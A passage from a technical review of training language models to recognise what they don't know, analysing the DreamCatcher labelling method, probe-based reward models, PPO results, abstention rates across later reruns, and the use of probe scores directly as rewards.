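DreamCatcher normalises the four scores before adding them because their raw values aren't comparable. According to *bge-large-en-v1.5*, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's page on one version of the embedding model, similarities from these models mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. Two unrelated texts may therefore have a similarity of 0.7, while an overlap of 0.7 means that the reply contains most of the reference. Without normalisation, a wrong name would lose a full point on overlap but only about 0.3 on similarity to the reference. Liang and colleagues don't specify their normalisation, which affects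 how much each score counts. Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 would still favour overlap, which is often exactly 0 or 1. Dividing each score by its standard deviation would give the four roughly equal influence.

### Three categories and their rankings

A reply counts as correct if its total score is above the median total and incorrect if it is below. The question's category depends on whether all its replies fall on the same side of the median. In the rankings, the "factual" reply is the one with the highest total and the "hallucinated" reply the one with the lowest. The uncertain reply needs no score because the category alone determines its place.

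| Category | Normal replies | Ranking, best first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | All above the cut | Factual, uncertain | 1 |
| Mixed | Some above, some below | Factual, uncertain, hallucinated | 3 |
| Unknown | All below the cut | Uncertain, hallucinated | 1 |

Liang and colleagues match the known category to State 1, the mixed category to State 2 and the unknown category to State 4. The pair from a known question ranks an answer above "I don't know", which discourages over-abstention. The pair from an unknown question reverses this ranking and pushes the model from State 4 towards State 3.

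Only mixed questions yield a pair that compares a right answer with a wrong one. They make up 8% to 10% of the data, so if each ranking of three replies becomes three pairs, these comparisons account for 7% to 8% of all pairs. The reward model therefore learns mostly when an answer should rank above an abstention, and it sees few examples that teach it to tell a true answer from a false one.

### A worked example

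This example uses two questions from the dataset, with invented replies and scores. The first is "Who directed the film House Arrest?", with the reference answer "Harry Winer". The second, originally in Chinese, asks which constellation contains the star cluster M25, and its reference answer translates roughly as "southern Sagittarius". The model writes three normal replies to each question. For House Arrest, it answers "Harry Winer" twice and "Chris Columbus" once. For M25, it answers "Sagittarius" once and "Scorpius" twice.

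In the example, normalising the two similarity scores means rescaling the range 0.6–1 to 0–1, so a raw similarity of 0.68 between the two directors becomes 0.2. The other two scores already run from 0 to 1. The median total for the whole dataset is 2.0.

| Reply | Similarity to other replies | Overlap with reference | Similarity to reference | Probe score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry Winer" (twice) | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.30 |
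| "Chris Columbus" | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| "Sagittarius" | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.30 |
| "Scorpius" (twice) | 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

Both questions are mixed, because each has replies on both sides of 2.0. The ranking for the film is "Harry Winer", then "I don't know", then "Chris Columbus". The ranking for the cluster is "Sagittarius", then "I don't know", then "Scorpius". "Sagittarius" is right but earns only half the overlap score, because the reference contains an extra word.

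Because the probe reads only the question, every reply gets the same probe score p. Let s_i be the sum of the other three scores for reply i, and m the median. Then

total_i = p + s_i

total_i − total_j = s_i − s_j

The probe score cancels out of the difference, so it cannot change the order of the replies. It can move all of them up or down together, and so across the cut:

- Known if p > m − (smallest s_i)
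- Unknown if p < m − (largest s_i)
- Mixed if p lies between these two values

For M25, the smallest s_i is 1.15 and the largest is 1.80. A question therefore counts as known if its probe score is above 0.85 and unknown if it is below 0.20.

| Probe score for M25 | Total for "Sagittarius" | Total for "Scorpius" | Category | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.25 | Unknown | "I don't know", "Scorpius" |
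| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.65 | Mixed | "Sagittarius", "I don't know", "Scorpius" |
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.05 | Known | "Sagittarius", "I don't know" |

"Sagittarius" leads by 0.65 in every row, but the model would learn different things from the three rankings. With the lowest probe score, the correct reply drops out of the training data and the model learns only to abstain. With the highest, it learns to answer, but no pair shows it that "Scorpius" is wrong.

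The House Arrest question would count as known only if its probe score were above 1.6, and as unknown only if it were below −0.6. Neither is possible, so the question stays mixed whatever its probe score. The probe matters most when a question's replies all have similar totals close to the median. An answer-level probe could also change the order of the replies.

### When the model repeats a mistake

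As with the probe's training labels, a model that always gives the same wrong name gets the full score for agreement. If it answers "Chris Columbus" every time, the two reference scores add only 0.2, for a total of 1.2 before the probe score. A probe score above 0.8 would bring the total past 2.0, and DreamCatcher would label the question as known. It would then rank "Chris Columbus" above "I don't know", and training would reward the hallucination.

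Such errors are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

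Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several replies and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, which is near or below chance. Probes that read the question and answer, trained and tested on the same dataset, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent ones. Question-level probes might behave differently, since they don't read the answer. But these results suggest that the two DreamCatcher scores that use no reference can fail on the same questions, leaving only the other two to detect the mistake.

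### The need for reference answers

Half of the scores therefore depend on knowing the right answer in advance. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference answers along with the questions, so the method is automatic but still needs labels. It requires a trusted text and a model that can write questions from it. Liang and colleagues mention the cost of using GPT-3.5 as one reason their dataset is fairly small, and they note that questions written this way lack variety in style.

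Removing the two reference scores can change the order of the replies. In the M25 example, "Sagittarius" would keep 0.50 for similarity to the other replies and "Scorpius" would keep 0.75. The probe score would add the same amount to each, so "Scorpius" would become the "factual" reply. Without references, the order depends entirely on which answer the model repeats most, and the probe cannot correct it.

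Word overlap with a reference answer is an unreliable test, as is the exact matching that Gekhman and colleagues examined. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers mark answers when they test hallucination detectors, compared ROUGE, which measures word overlap, with a language model judge, GPT-4o mini. It checked both against three human annotators on 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Both methods caught about 96% of the hallucinations that the annotators identified, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% for the judge. The study deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

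The same study found that BERTScore, which compares meanings using embeddings, matched the judge's verdicts less well than plain ROUGE did. BERTScore's AUROC was 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE. DreamCatcher uses a different overlap formula and compares whole texts, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that replacing the two reference scores with a language model judge would give more reliable labels.

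### The median cut

A median splits any set of numbers in half, so DreamCatcher will count about half of all replies as correct, however much the model knows. The preference data statistics in the table are consistent with this. The table also lists each model's MMLU score before training. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions that roughly measures general knowledge.

| Model | Language of questions | Total | Known | Unknown | Mixed | MMLU |
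|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat 14B | English and Chinese | 12,799 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-chat 7B | Chinese | 7,201 | 52% | 40% | 8% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | English | 6,600 | 48% | 44% | 8% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | English | 6,680 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 45.9% |
| Ziya-reader 13B | English and Chinese | 12,558 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 49.5% |

The MMLU scores span 18 points, but the known share ranges only from 45% to 52%, and the model with the best MMLU score does not have the largest share. Liang and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. The median cut may explain it, but this is a loose inference from their tables because the models did not all answer the same questions.

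If 52% of Qwen-chat 7B's questions have every reply above the cut, then more than half of its replies are above it, so the cut can't be their strict median. The researchers may have calculated the median over a larger set, such as one that also included the uncertain replies, which would tend to score low and pull the median down.

The median is a relative threshold, like the two cuts used for the probe's labels, and the mistakes it causes carry over into the preference pairs. Many pairs would reward a weak model for inventing an answer over admitting ignorance, or teach a strong model to abstain on questions it can answer. The method works best for a model that gets about half of the questions right, which a designer could aim for by adjusting their difficulty.

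The median also keeps the borderline cases, since a reply just above it counts as much as one far above it. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, take the opposite approach. They fit a linear probe to 10,000 trivia questions and calculate how far each new question's hidden state h lies from the probe's dividing line:

d = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

They keep only the 25% of questions with the largest d. The model then trains directly on these, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the probe predicts it can't answer, so the method needs no preference pairs. On a combined score for answering and abstaining well, Llama 3 8B reached 77.1 on trivia questions, compared with 75.7 for a version that used probe labels without filtering. For Qwen3 8B the scores were 77.6 and 73.3. DreamCatcher could add filtering by dropping questions whose replies have totals near the median,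 but this would also remove many of the mixed questions, which are the only source of pairs with a right and a wrong answer.

### The human check

To test DreamCatcher's labels, Liang and colleagues drew 200 entries at random from the data, half in Chinese and half in English. A person labelled them without seeing the tool's labels. In the table, precision is the share of entries DreamCatcher labelled "correct" that the person also labelled "correct", and recall is the share of entries the person labelled "correct" that DreamCatcher also labelled "correct".

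| Language | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| Chinese | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| English | 86% | 76% | 98% |

If the English half contained 100 entries, its figures match a split in which both DreamCatcher and the person labelled 42 correct, DreamCatcher alone labelled 13 correct and the person alone labelled 1 correct. DreamCatcher would then have labelled 55 entries correct and the person 43. A cut at the median would produce this kind of excess if the model got fewer than half of the questions right. In Chinese, the errors were split more evenly between entries wrongly labelled correct and entries wrongly labelled incorrect.

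With 200 entries, the margin of error on the 81% is about 5 points either way. The 9-point gap between the languages could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only about 100 entries. Liang and colleagues also used a single annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed.

The check covers the label produced by all four scores together. Liang and colleagues don't report agreement for DreamCatcher without the probe score, so it is unknown whether the probe made the labels more accurate. The probe may have added little, because they trained it on labels derived from the other three scores.

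## Training the reward model and the policy, and what was gained

PPO needs a numerical score for each reply the policy writes, but DreamCatcher's pairs only record which of two replies is better. Liang and colleagues therefore use a reward model to supply the scores. They copy the model they want to improve and replace its final layer, which turns a hidden state into a probability for each possible next token, with a linear layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network for one pass through the data with the usual loss for preference pairs.

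This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The loss also always falls a little when that difference widens. The scores can therefore drift or grow without limit. Liang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps them within a reasonable range.

They train the reward model on equal amounts of Wikipedia questions and general-purpose data, because a model trained only on factual questions might score other requests badly. About half of the training data therefore has nothing to do with the probe.

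### A reward model with the policy's own knowledge

Liang and colleagues start the reward model and the policy from the same weights so that both have the same knowledge, since the right reply depends on what the policy knows. A reward model built from a stronger model might recognise "Harry Winer" as correct and rank that answer above "I don't know", even if the policy had never learned the name.

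They tested each reward model on preference data that it had not seen in training.

| Model | Unknown questions | Known questions | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat 14B | 87.1% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 81.6% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 89.2% | 78.9% | 57.6% |
| Ziya-reader 13B | 82.4% | 93.5% | 64.5% |

A reward model that always preferred answers would score 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones, so these models had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. Accuracy on both rose quickly during training, and Liang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be using the knowledge state it inherited from the original model. That is plausible, but the labels include the score of a probe on that same model's hidden states, so a copy of the model can reproduce them more easily. The wording of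 a question also indicates much of its difficulty. Liang and colleagues didn't train a reward model from different weights, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Some of the reward models make one type of error more often than the other. The reward model for Qwen-chat 7B preferred "I don't know" on about a third of the known questions, so it would have pushed the policy to abstain too often on them. The reward model for Ziya-reader made that mistake on only 6.5% of known questions but preferred a made-up answer on 17.6% of unknown ones.

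On mixed questions, four of the five reward models were right only 58% to 65% of the time, while the one for Qwen-chat 14B was right 77.8% of the time. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one and gives "Harry Winer" and "Chris Columbus" the same score. If that score is higher than the one for "I don't know", the model ranks the true answer correctly against the abstention and the false answer wrongly. If the score is lower, the reverse happens. The model therefore gets one of those two pairs right and has an even chance on the third, which compares the two names, so it averages 50%. If Liang and colleagues counted each pair separately, the four weaker reward models were only 8 to 15 points better than this.

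The policy therefore received a fairly good signal about whether to answer a question but, except for Qwen-chat 14B, a poor one about which answer to give. This signal is suited to moving the model from State 4, where it invents an answer, to State 3, where it admits ignorance. It does little for State 2, where the model has the fact but gets the answer wrong.

### PPO with supplied first words and no penalty for drift

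PPO has few abstentions to reinforce when the policy almost never abstains. If the policy wrote "I don't know" once in a thousand replies, only about 6% of 64-reply batches would contain an abstention. Liang and colleagues therefore append the first few tokens of the preferred reply to some training prompts. For a question the model can't answer, the prompt might end with "I don't", and the policy writes the rest.

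*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, without such help, giving them a fixed reward for abstaining. On medical multiple-choice questions, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.3 took Granite from almost no abstentions to abstaining on everything. Qwen abstained on 41% of questions at the highest setting, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions the same training failed to reduce hallucination, mainly because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it.

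A drawback of the supplied tokens is that they don't count towards the loss. PPO reinforces only the words that follow them, so it doesn't directly make the policy more likely to begin a reply with "I don't". The policy would have to learn when to abstain through training on prompts without supplied tokens, or as a side effect of changes to the weights that all its replies share. Liang and colleagues report no run without the supplied tokens, so the size of the tokens' effect is unknown.

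They also set the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to the original model, to zero for all five models. Without it, only PPO's small steps and a low learning rate (10⁻⁶, a fifth of the reward model's) limit how far the policy can drift. The paper doesn't explain this choice, but the penalty does make it harder to learn to abstain. If the original model abstains on a question with a probability of 0.001 and the trained one always abstains, the KL term for that question is at least log(1/0.001), or about 6.9. With a penalty factor β of 0.1, the policy would lose at least 0.69 of reward for a reply that the reward model scores higher. Without the penalty, however, the policy can move towards any kind of reply that the reward model scores too highly, and these reward models made many mistakes.

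### Benchmarks before and after

Liang and colleagues compared each model before and after training on eight benchmarks. MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU consist of exam questions, the last two in Chinese. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. ARC consists of school science questions. The paper cites a different test with the same initials, a collection of visual puzzles, but scores of 59% to 87% fit only the science questions. They also ran TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

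| Model | Average of eight benchmarks | Average gain without ARC (points) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat 14B | 53.0% → 56.2% | 2.0 | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 46.8% → 48.5% | 0.2 | 49.1% → 50.3% |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 38.2% → 38.8% | 0.7 | 21.5% → 20.9% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 33.9% → 34.5% | 0.4 | 27.5% → 28.3% |
| Ziya-reader 13B | 41.7% → 42.2% | 0.0 | 34.8% → 37.9% |

All five models' averages rose, but three rose by less than one point. Much of the gain for the two Qwen models came from ARC, where the 14B model improved from 76.5% to 87.2% and the 7B model from 63.1% to 75.4%. On MMLU, the broadest test of factual knowledge in English, the five models gained between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

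The result for Qwen-chat 7B is odd if the cause was better use of the model's knowledge. Its factual training questions were all in Chinese, yet its scores on the two Chinese exams fell by 0.3 and 2.1 points, while its score on ARC, a multiple-choice test of English science questions, rose by 12.3. One possible explanation is that Liang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in their training data. Practice with the format could raise the ARC score without changing how the model handles facts it does or doesn't know.

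Most of the TruthfulQA changes are small too. The full test has 817 questions, so Qwen-chat 7B gained about ten questions, Llama 2-chat 7B gained about seven, and Llama 2-chat 13B lost about five. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qwen-chat 14B gained 5.4 points, or about 44 questions, which is probably not due to chance. Its reward model was also by far the most accurate on mixed questions, which fits the idea that it received a more useful signal about which answer to give, though one model out of five is weak evidence.

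Scores on the eight benchmarks count only correct answers, so a model that learned to say "I don't know" would gain nothing and could lose points. The results are therefore little evidence about State 4, the case the reward models were best suited to. The scores could reflect a move from State 2 to State 1, but the reward models were mostly poor at that. Something other than knowledge feedback may have caused part of the improvement.

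### What the comparison leaves out

Liang and colleagues don't report how often their models abstained before or after training. Without that figure, or a count of correct, wrong and declined answers on factual questions, we can't tell whether the models got better at recognising what they don't know. Accuracy can also rise because a model abstains less and guesses more.

They also compare each trained model only with its own starting point. Several parts of the training setup changed at once, and each could have raised the scores.

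| Possible cause of the gains | Run that would test it |
|---|---|
| PPO with general-purpose preference data | The same training without the factual pairs |
| The reference answers and the agreement between replies | DreamCatcher without the probe score |
| Practice with multiple-choice questions | The same training without them |
| The probe | The full method compared with all of these |

The most important missing experiment is a run without the probe score. The probe can only move questions between DreamCatcher's categories, so removing it might have changed few of the pairs. Liang and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF usually lowers benchmark scores and that their method avoids this on knowledge tasks, but they didn't run ordinary RLHF on the same models with the same data. The gains come from the whole method, and these experiments can't isolate the probe's contribution.

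A later study, *UAlign* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024), came close to making the missing comparison. Its baselines on Llama 3 8B included the method of Liang and colleagues, whose reward model drew on probing and consistency checks, and PPO with a reward model trained only to judge whether an answer is correct. These two baselines differed mainly in their reward models.

Their two measures differ from the ones defined earlier. They call a question known if at least one of ten sampled answers is correct. Precision is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, and truthfulness is the share of all questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused.

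| Method | Precision, three familiar datasets | Truthfulness, three familiar datasets | Precision, new dataset | Truthfulness, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 65.62 | 40.32 | 77.35 | 52.98 |
| Ordinary PPO | 68.03 | 41.72 | 72.18 | 48.43 |
| Probe-based RLKF | 68.11 | 41.04 | 74.95 | 52.46 |

On the types of question used in training, the two kinds of PPO performed almost equally well. On a new set of questions in several languages, RLKF beat ordinary PPO by 2.8 points of precision and 4.0 of truthfulness, but the untrained model beat both. This is some evidence for RLKF, since it may have done less damage outside its training data. These are averages from one reimplementation, by researchers with a competing method, so a difference of a point or two means little. The results show no evidence of a large benefit from the probe.

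### Sampling-based RLKF on Llama 2 7B

Xu and colleagues report the abstention figures that the probe-based paper lacks and compare their method with ordinary RLHF. They trained only Llama 2-chat 7B, without a probe. For arithmetic questions, a calculator supplies the right answer, and the preference pair for each question depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct.

| Sampled answers | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
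|---|---|---|
| All correct | A correct answer | A refusal |
| Some correct | A correct answer | A wrong answer |
| None correct | A refusal | A wrong answer |

In the middle row, DreamCatcher would also rank an abstention between the right answer and the wrong one. The ranking here omits it, so questions that the model sometimes gets right do not train it to refuse.

For the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, Xu and colleagues ignored the answer key to simulate a setting without one. Agreement between the model's sampled answers determines whether each preference pair favours answering or refusing. No pair compares two answers, and a mistake the model makes consistently counts as knowledge.

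The reward model trained first on general preference data about helpfulness and then on the new pairs, 10,000 from arithmetic and 2,000 from GSM8K. PPO then ran on 3,000 arithmetic questions and 1,000 GSM8K problems, with a KL penalty. The baselines were:

- the original model with no system prompt, and with a cautious one that tells it not to share false information;
- the model with ten examples in its prompt, five of them answers and five refusals;
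- PPO with a fixed rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer;
- ordinary RLHF, which uses the same training prompts but a reward model that has seen only the helpfulness data.

Xu and colleagues report truthfulness and accuracy, and the difference between the two is the abstention rate. On arithmetic, the untrained model had a truthfulness of 40.6% and an accuracy of 36.1%, so it abstained on 4.5% of the questions. After RLKF the figures were 88.1% and 31.9%, so it abstained on 56.2%. The table gives the abstention rate for every method, calculated this way.

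| Method | Arithmetic: correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Precision | GSM8K: correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 4.5 / 59.4 | 37.8% | 24.6 / 1.6 / 73.8 | 25.0% |
| Cautious prompt | 24.1 / 44.9 / 31.0 | 43.7% | 10.4 / 53.9 / 35.7 | 22.6% |
| Examples in prompt | 37.3 / 8.1 / 54.6 | 40.6% | 8.0 / 57.5 / 34.5 | 18.8% |
| PPO with fixed rule | 27.6 / 40.0 / 32.4 | 46.0% | 8.6 / 51.0 / 40.4 | 17.6% |
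| Ordinary RLHF | 27.4 / 31.7 / 40.9 | 40.1% | 17.4 / 25.5 / 57.1 | 20.1% |
| Sampling-based RLKF | 31.9 / 56.2 / 11.9 | 72.8% | 17.0 / 42.6 / 40.4 | 29.6% |

On arithmetic, RLKF cut wrong answers from 59.4% to 11.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, avoiding about eleven errors for each correct answer lost. If the model had refused equally often but at random, its accuracy would have dropped to 16.6%, so it had clearly learned something about which sums it would get wrong.

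On GSM8K the model lost 7.6 points of accuracy and avoided 33.4 points of errors, or between four and five errors for each correct answer lost. Refusing the same number of problems at random would have left accuracy at 14.4% instead of 17.0%, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which problems to decline. The reward model was also weak on GSM8K, where its training labels came from agreement between samples. It chose the right reply in 67.1% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 84.3% of arithmetic pairs.

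Compared with the cautious prompt, RLKF raised accuracy by 7.8 points on arithmetic and 6.6 points on GSM8K, but wrong answers on GSM8K also rose, from 35.7% to 40.4%. A designer who switched to RLKF from using no prompt would lose some correct answers but get far fewer wrong ones.

Ordinary RLHF on the same prompts also made the model more willing to refuse than it was without a system prompt, but its precision on arithmetic was only 40.1%, compared with 72.8% with the knowledge pairs. Since both runs used PPO and the same questions, the difference is good evidence that the knowledge pairs caused the improvement. The probe-based paper lacks this kind of evidence.

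The model may still have learned a fairly coarse rule. After training, it abstained on 4.4% of additions, 57.4% of subtractions, 72.7% of divisions and 89.9% of multiplications. Refusing almost all multiplications would remove many errors even if the model could not tell which individual problems it would get wrong. But it chose well which few multiplications to attempt, and got about 83% of them right.

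Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on TriviaQA, whose questions are closer to the factual ones used in the probe-based method. With no system prompt, Llama 2 answered 58.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 2.3%. After RLKF it answered 50.1% correctly and abstained on 31.8%, and its wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1%. If it had abstained equally often but at random, it would have answered 41.1% correctly. The result falls between those for arithmetic and GSM8K.

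They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the preferred reply from each arithmetic pair. This raised arithmetic accuracy to 52.4%, probably because many of the preferred replies were correct sums. The model's reliability score, which weighs accuracy against truthfulness, was 61.2%, higher than RLKF's 56.5%. But the fine-tuned model refused about 80% of GSM8K problems and answered only 4.7% correctly. RLKF did better on problems without an answer key, though its training, unlike the fine-tuning, included GSM8K prompts.

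The two RLKF papers have one model and one benchmark in common, Llama 2-chat 7B and GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 25.9% to 23.7% after training in Liang and colleagues' experiment, and from 24.6% to 17.0% in Xu and colleagues'. Only Xu and colleagues, who used a sampling-based method, counted abstentions, and they found that these replaced most of the lost answers.

### Later reruns of sampling-based RLKF

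Both papers date from 2024 and used chat models that their developers have since replaced several times. Researchers have also pursued reliability in other settings. For example, *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) uses fine-tuning and preference optimisation to reduce errors when a model calls external tools. Two studies also reran RLKF on newer small models as a baseline for their own methods.

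*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of factual questions. Its version of RLKF is probably sampling-based, since it identifies a model's unknown questions by sampling 256 answers to each. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. It built the pairs by sampling but replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

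The table shows the results without retrieval, as correct / abstained / wrong percentages. The precision figures follow from those percentages.

| Study and questions | Model | Before | After RLKF | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, average of four sets | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 24.9 / 40.4 / 34.7 | 38% → 42% |
| Wei, average of four sets | Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 16.5 / 44.4 / 39.1 | 27% → 30% |
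| Gao, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 41% → 41% |
| Gao, Natural Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 | 34% → 44% |
| Gao, TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 / 17.0 / 33.3 | 41.7 / 1.7 / 56.6 | 60% → 42% |
| Gao, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 | 82% → 58% |

Wrong answers fell sharply in the first four rows, as in the original experiments. But precision rose by four points or less in three of those rows, so the models were abstaining more without getting much better at choosing when to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B lost ten points of accuracy on Natural Questions, about as much as if it had refused at random.

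The last two rows show results on questions unlike those used in training. Qwen 2.5 7B almost stopped abstaining on TriviaQA and made many more errors, and Llama 3.1 8B's errors on ARC more than doubled. These two are among the worst cases, but Gao and colleagues found that all the methods that build their training data in advance generalized poorly to new datasets. They attribute this partly to the data reflecting what the model could answer before training, while its abilities change during training.

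It is unclear from the reruns how good the original method is. Gao and colleagues dropped the reward model and PPO, and all three later studies, including that of Xue and colleagues, compared RLKF with their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Wei and colleagues still found that it led to fewer errors than ordinary RLHF. Llama 3.1 8B gave 57.8% wrong answers after RLHF, more than before training, and 34.7% after RLKF. With a reward that scores each reply directly, without preference pairs, it gave 20.5% wrong answers, and its accuracy was 31.0%, almost the same as before training.

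## Paying the model with the probe's own score

Preference pairs reduce the probe's scores to a ranking of two replies, and a reward model trained on that ranking adds its own errors. Using the probe's score as the reward skips both steps, so a reply that scores 0.9 can receive a higher reward than one that scores 0.6. Researchers still need reference answers or a fact checker to fit the probe, but not during reinforcement learning. How much the policy can learn this way depends on what the probe reads.

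### One reward for every answer

Suppose a question-level probe gives a probability p(q) that the model can answer question q. A natural reward is p(q) for any answer and 1 − p(q) for an abstention. The best policy under this reward sensibly answers when p(q) is above 0.5 and abstains otherwise. But all answers to a question get the same reward, just as they all had the same probe score in DreamCatcher. A policy that replied "Chris Columbus" to every question about a film's director would get as much reward as one that always named the right person. Only a separate penalty, such as the KL term, would keep the policy's answers close to the original model's.

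The table shows a GRPO group of four replies to the House Arrest question. The question-level probe gives a score of 0.7. The hypothetical answer-level probe gives 0.9 to the right name and 0.2 to the wrong one. An abstention earns a fixed 0.5.

| Reply | Question-level reward | Advantage | Answer-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry Winer" | 0.7 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.57 |
| "Chris Columbus" (twice) | 0.7 | +0.58 | 0.2 | −0.87 |
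| "I don't know" | 0.3 | −1.73 | 0.5 | +0.17 |

With the question-level probe, training makes both the true name and the false one more likely. This reward can teach a model when to abstain (State 4 to State 3) and discourage it from abstaining too often, but it can't turn a State 2 error into a correct answer.

It also gives the model nothing to learn from in a group that contains only answers, since they all earn the same reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing training tasks, reports a similar problem. A probe could be accurate and well calibrated on held-out examples and still give almost no learning signal if it scored all of the policy's samples alike. The paper therefore also measures how much the reward varies across samples from the starting model.

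### Telling answers to one question apart

An answer-level probe avoids this limit only if it can rank different answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on two reasoning models, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B, with ten sampled replies to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets. The probe read the hidden state after the model's reasoning, just before its final answer. Among replies to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. On each dataset, this within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC over all replies. Choosing the reply with the highest probe score did about as well as choosing the most common answer.

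So the probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, though it scored each reply individually. Gekhman and colleagues had more success when they trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions, so the training data may explain part of the difference.

Xi and colleagues used their probe's scores as confidence estimates instead of rewards. They replaced the confidence figures in the model's replies with these scores and fine-tuned a base model on the edited text. On unfamiliar datasets, this cut Qwen's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving all replies to the same question their average probe score lowered the error further, to 0.099, which suggests the differences between those replies' scores were mostly noise.

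Results in maths are more encouraging. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a small linear scorer on the hidden states from every token and layer of a solution. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B got 47.2% of problems right with one attempt. Accuracy rose to 62.6% when the scorer chose among 64 attempts, and to 53.4% when the best of the much larger reward models they tested did so. A mistake in a long calculation may leave more traces in the hidden states than a wrong name does, but the scorer was also trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. Guo and colleagues used it only to choose among finished answers, not to train the model.

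A designer can also add a second signal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for *search agents*, models that look up evidence before they reply. Answers are scored against an answer key, and the reward for refusing is set by an estimate for each question. The estimate doesn't come from a probe, but a question-level probe could supply it, since the probe would no longer need to judge the answer.

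### RLFR: checking one claim at a time

Prasad and colleagues developed the most complete method of this kind at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They published it in February 2026 as Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model from Google. Because the method deals with long factual texts, the model decides what to do about individual doubtful claims rather than whether to answer a question.

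1. The model writes a text in reply to a prompt from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 requests on subjects such as biography, medicine and law.
2. A localisation probe finds the claims. For each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before.
3. A classification probe reads the hidden states across each claim and estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. Claims with a probability of at least 0.7 count as flagged.
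4. In a separate context, the policy sees a flagged claim and chooses to maintain it, retract it or correct it. It then writes a short continuation that carries out the choice, often opening with words like "actually, let me check that".
5. A third or fourth probe scores the continuation, depending on whether it is a correction or a retraction.

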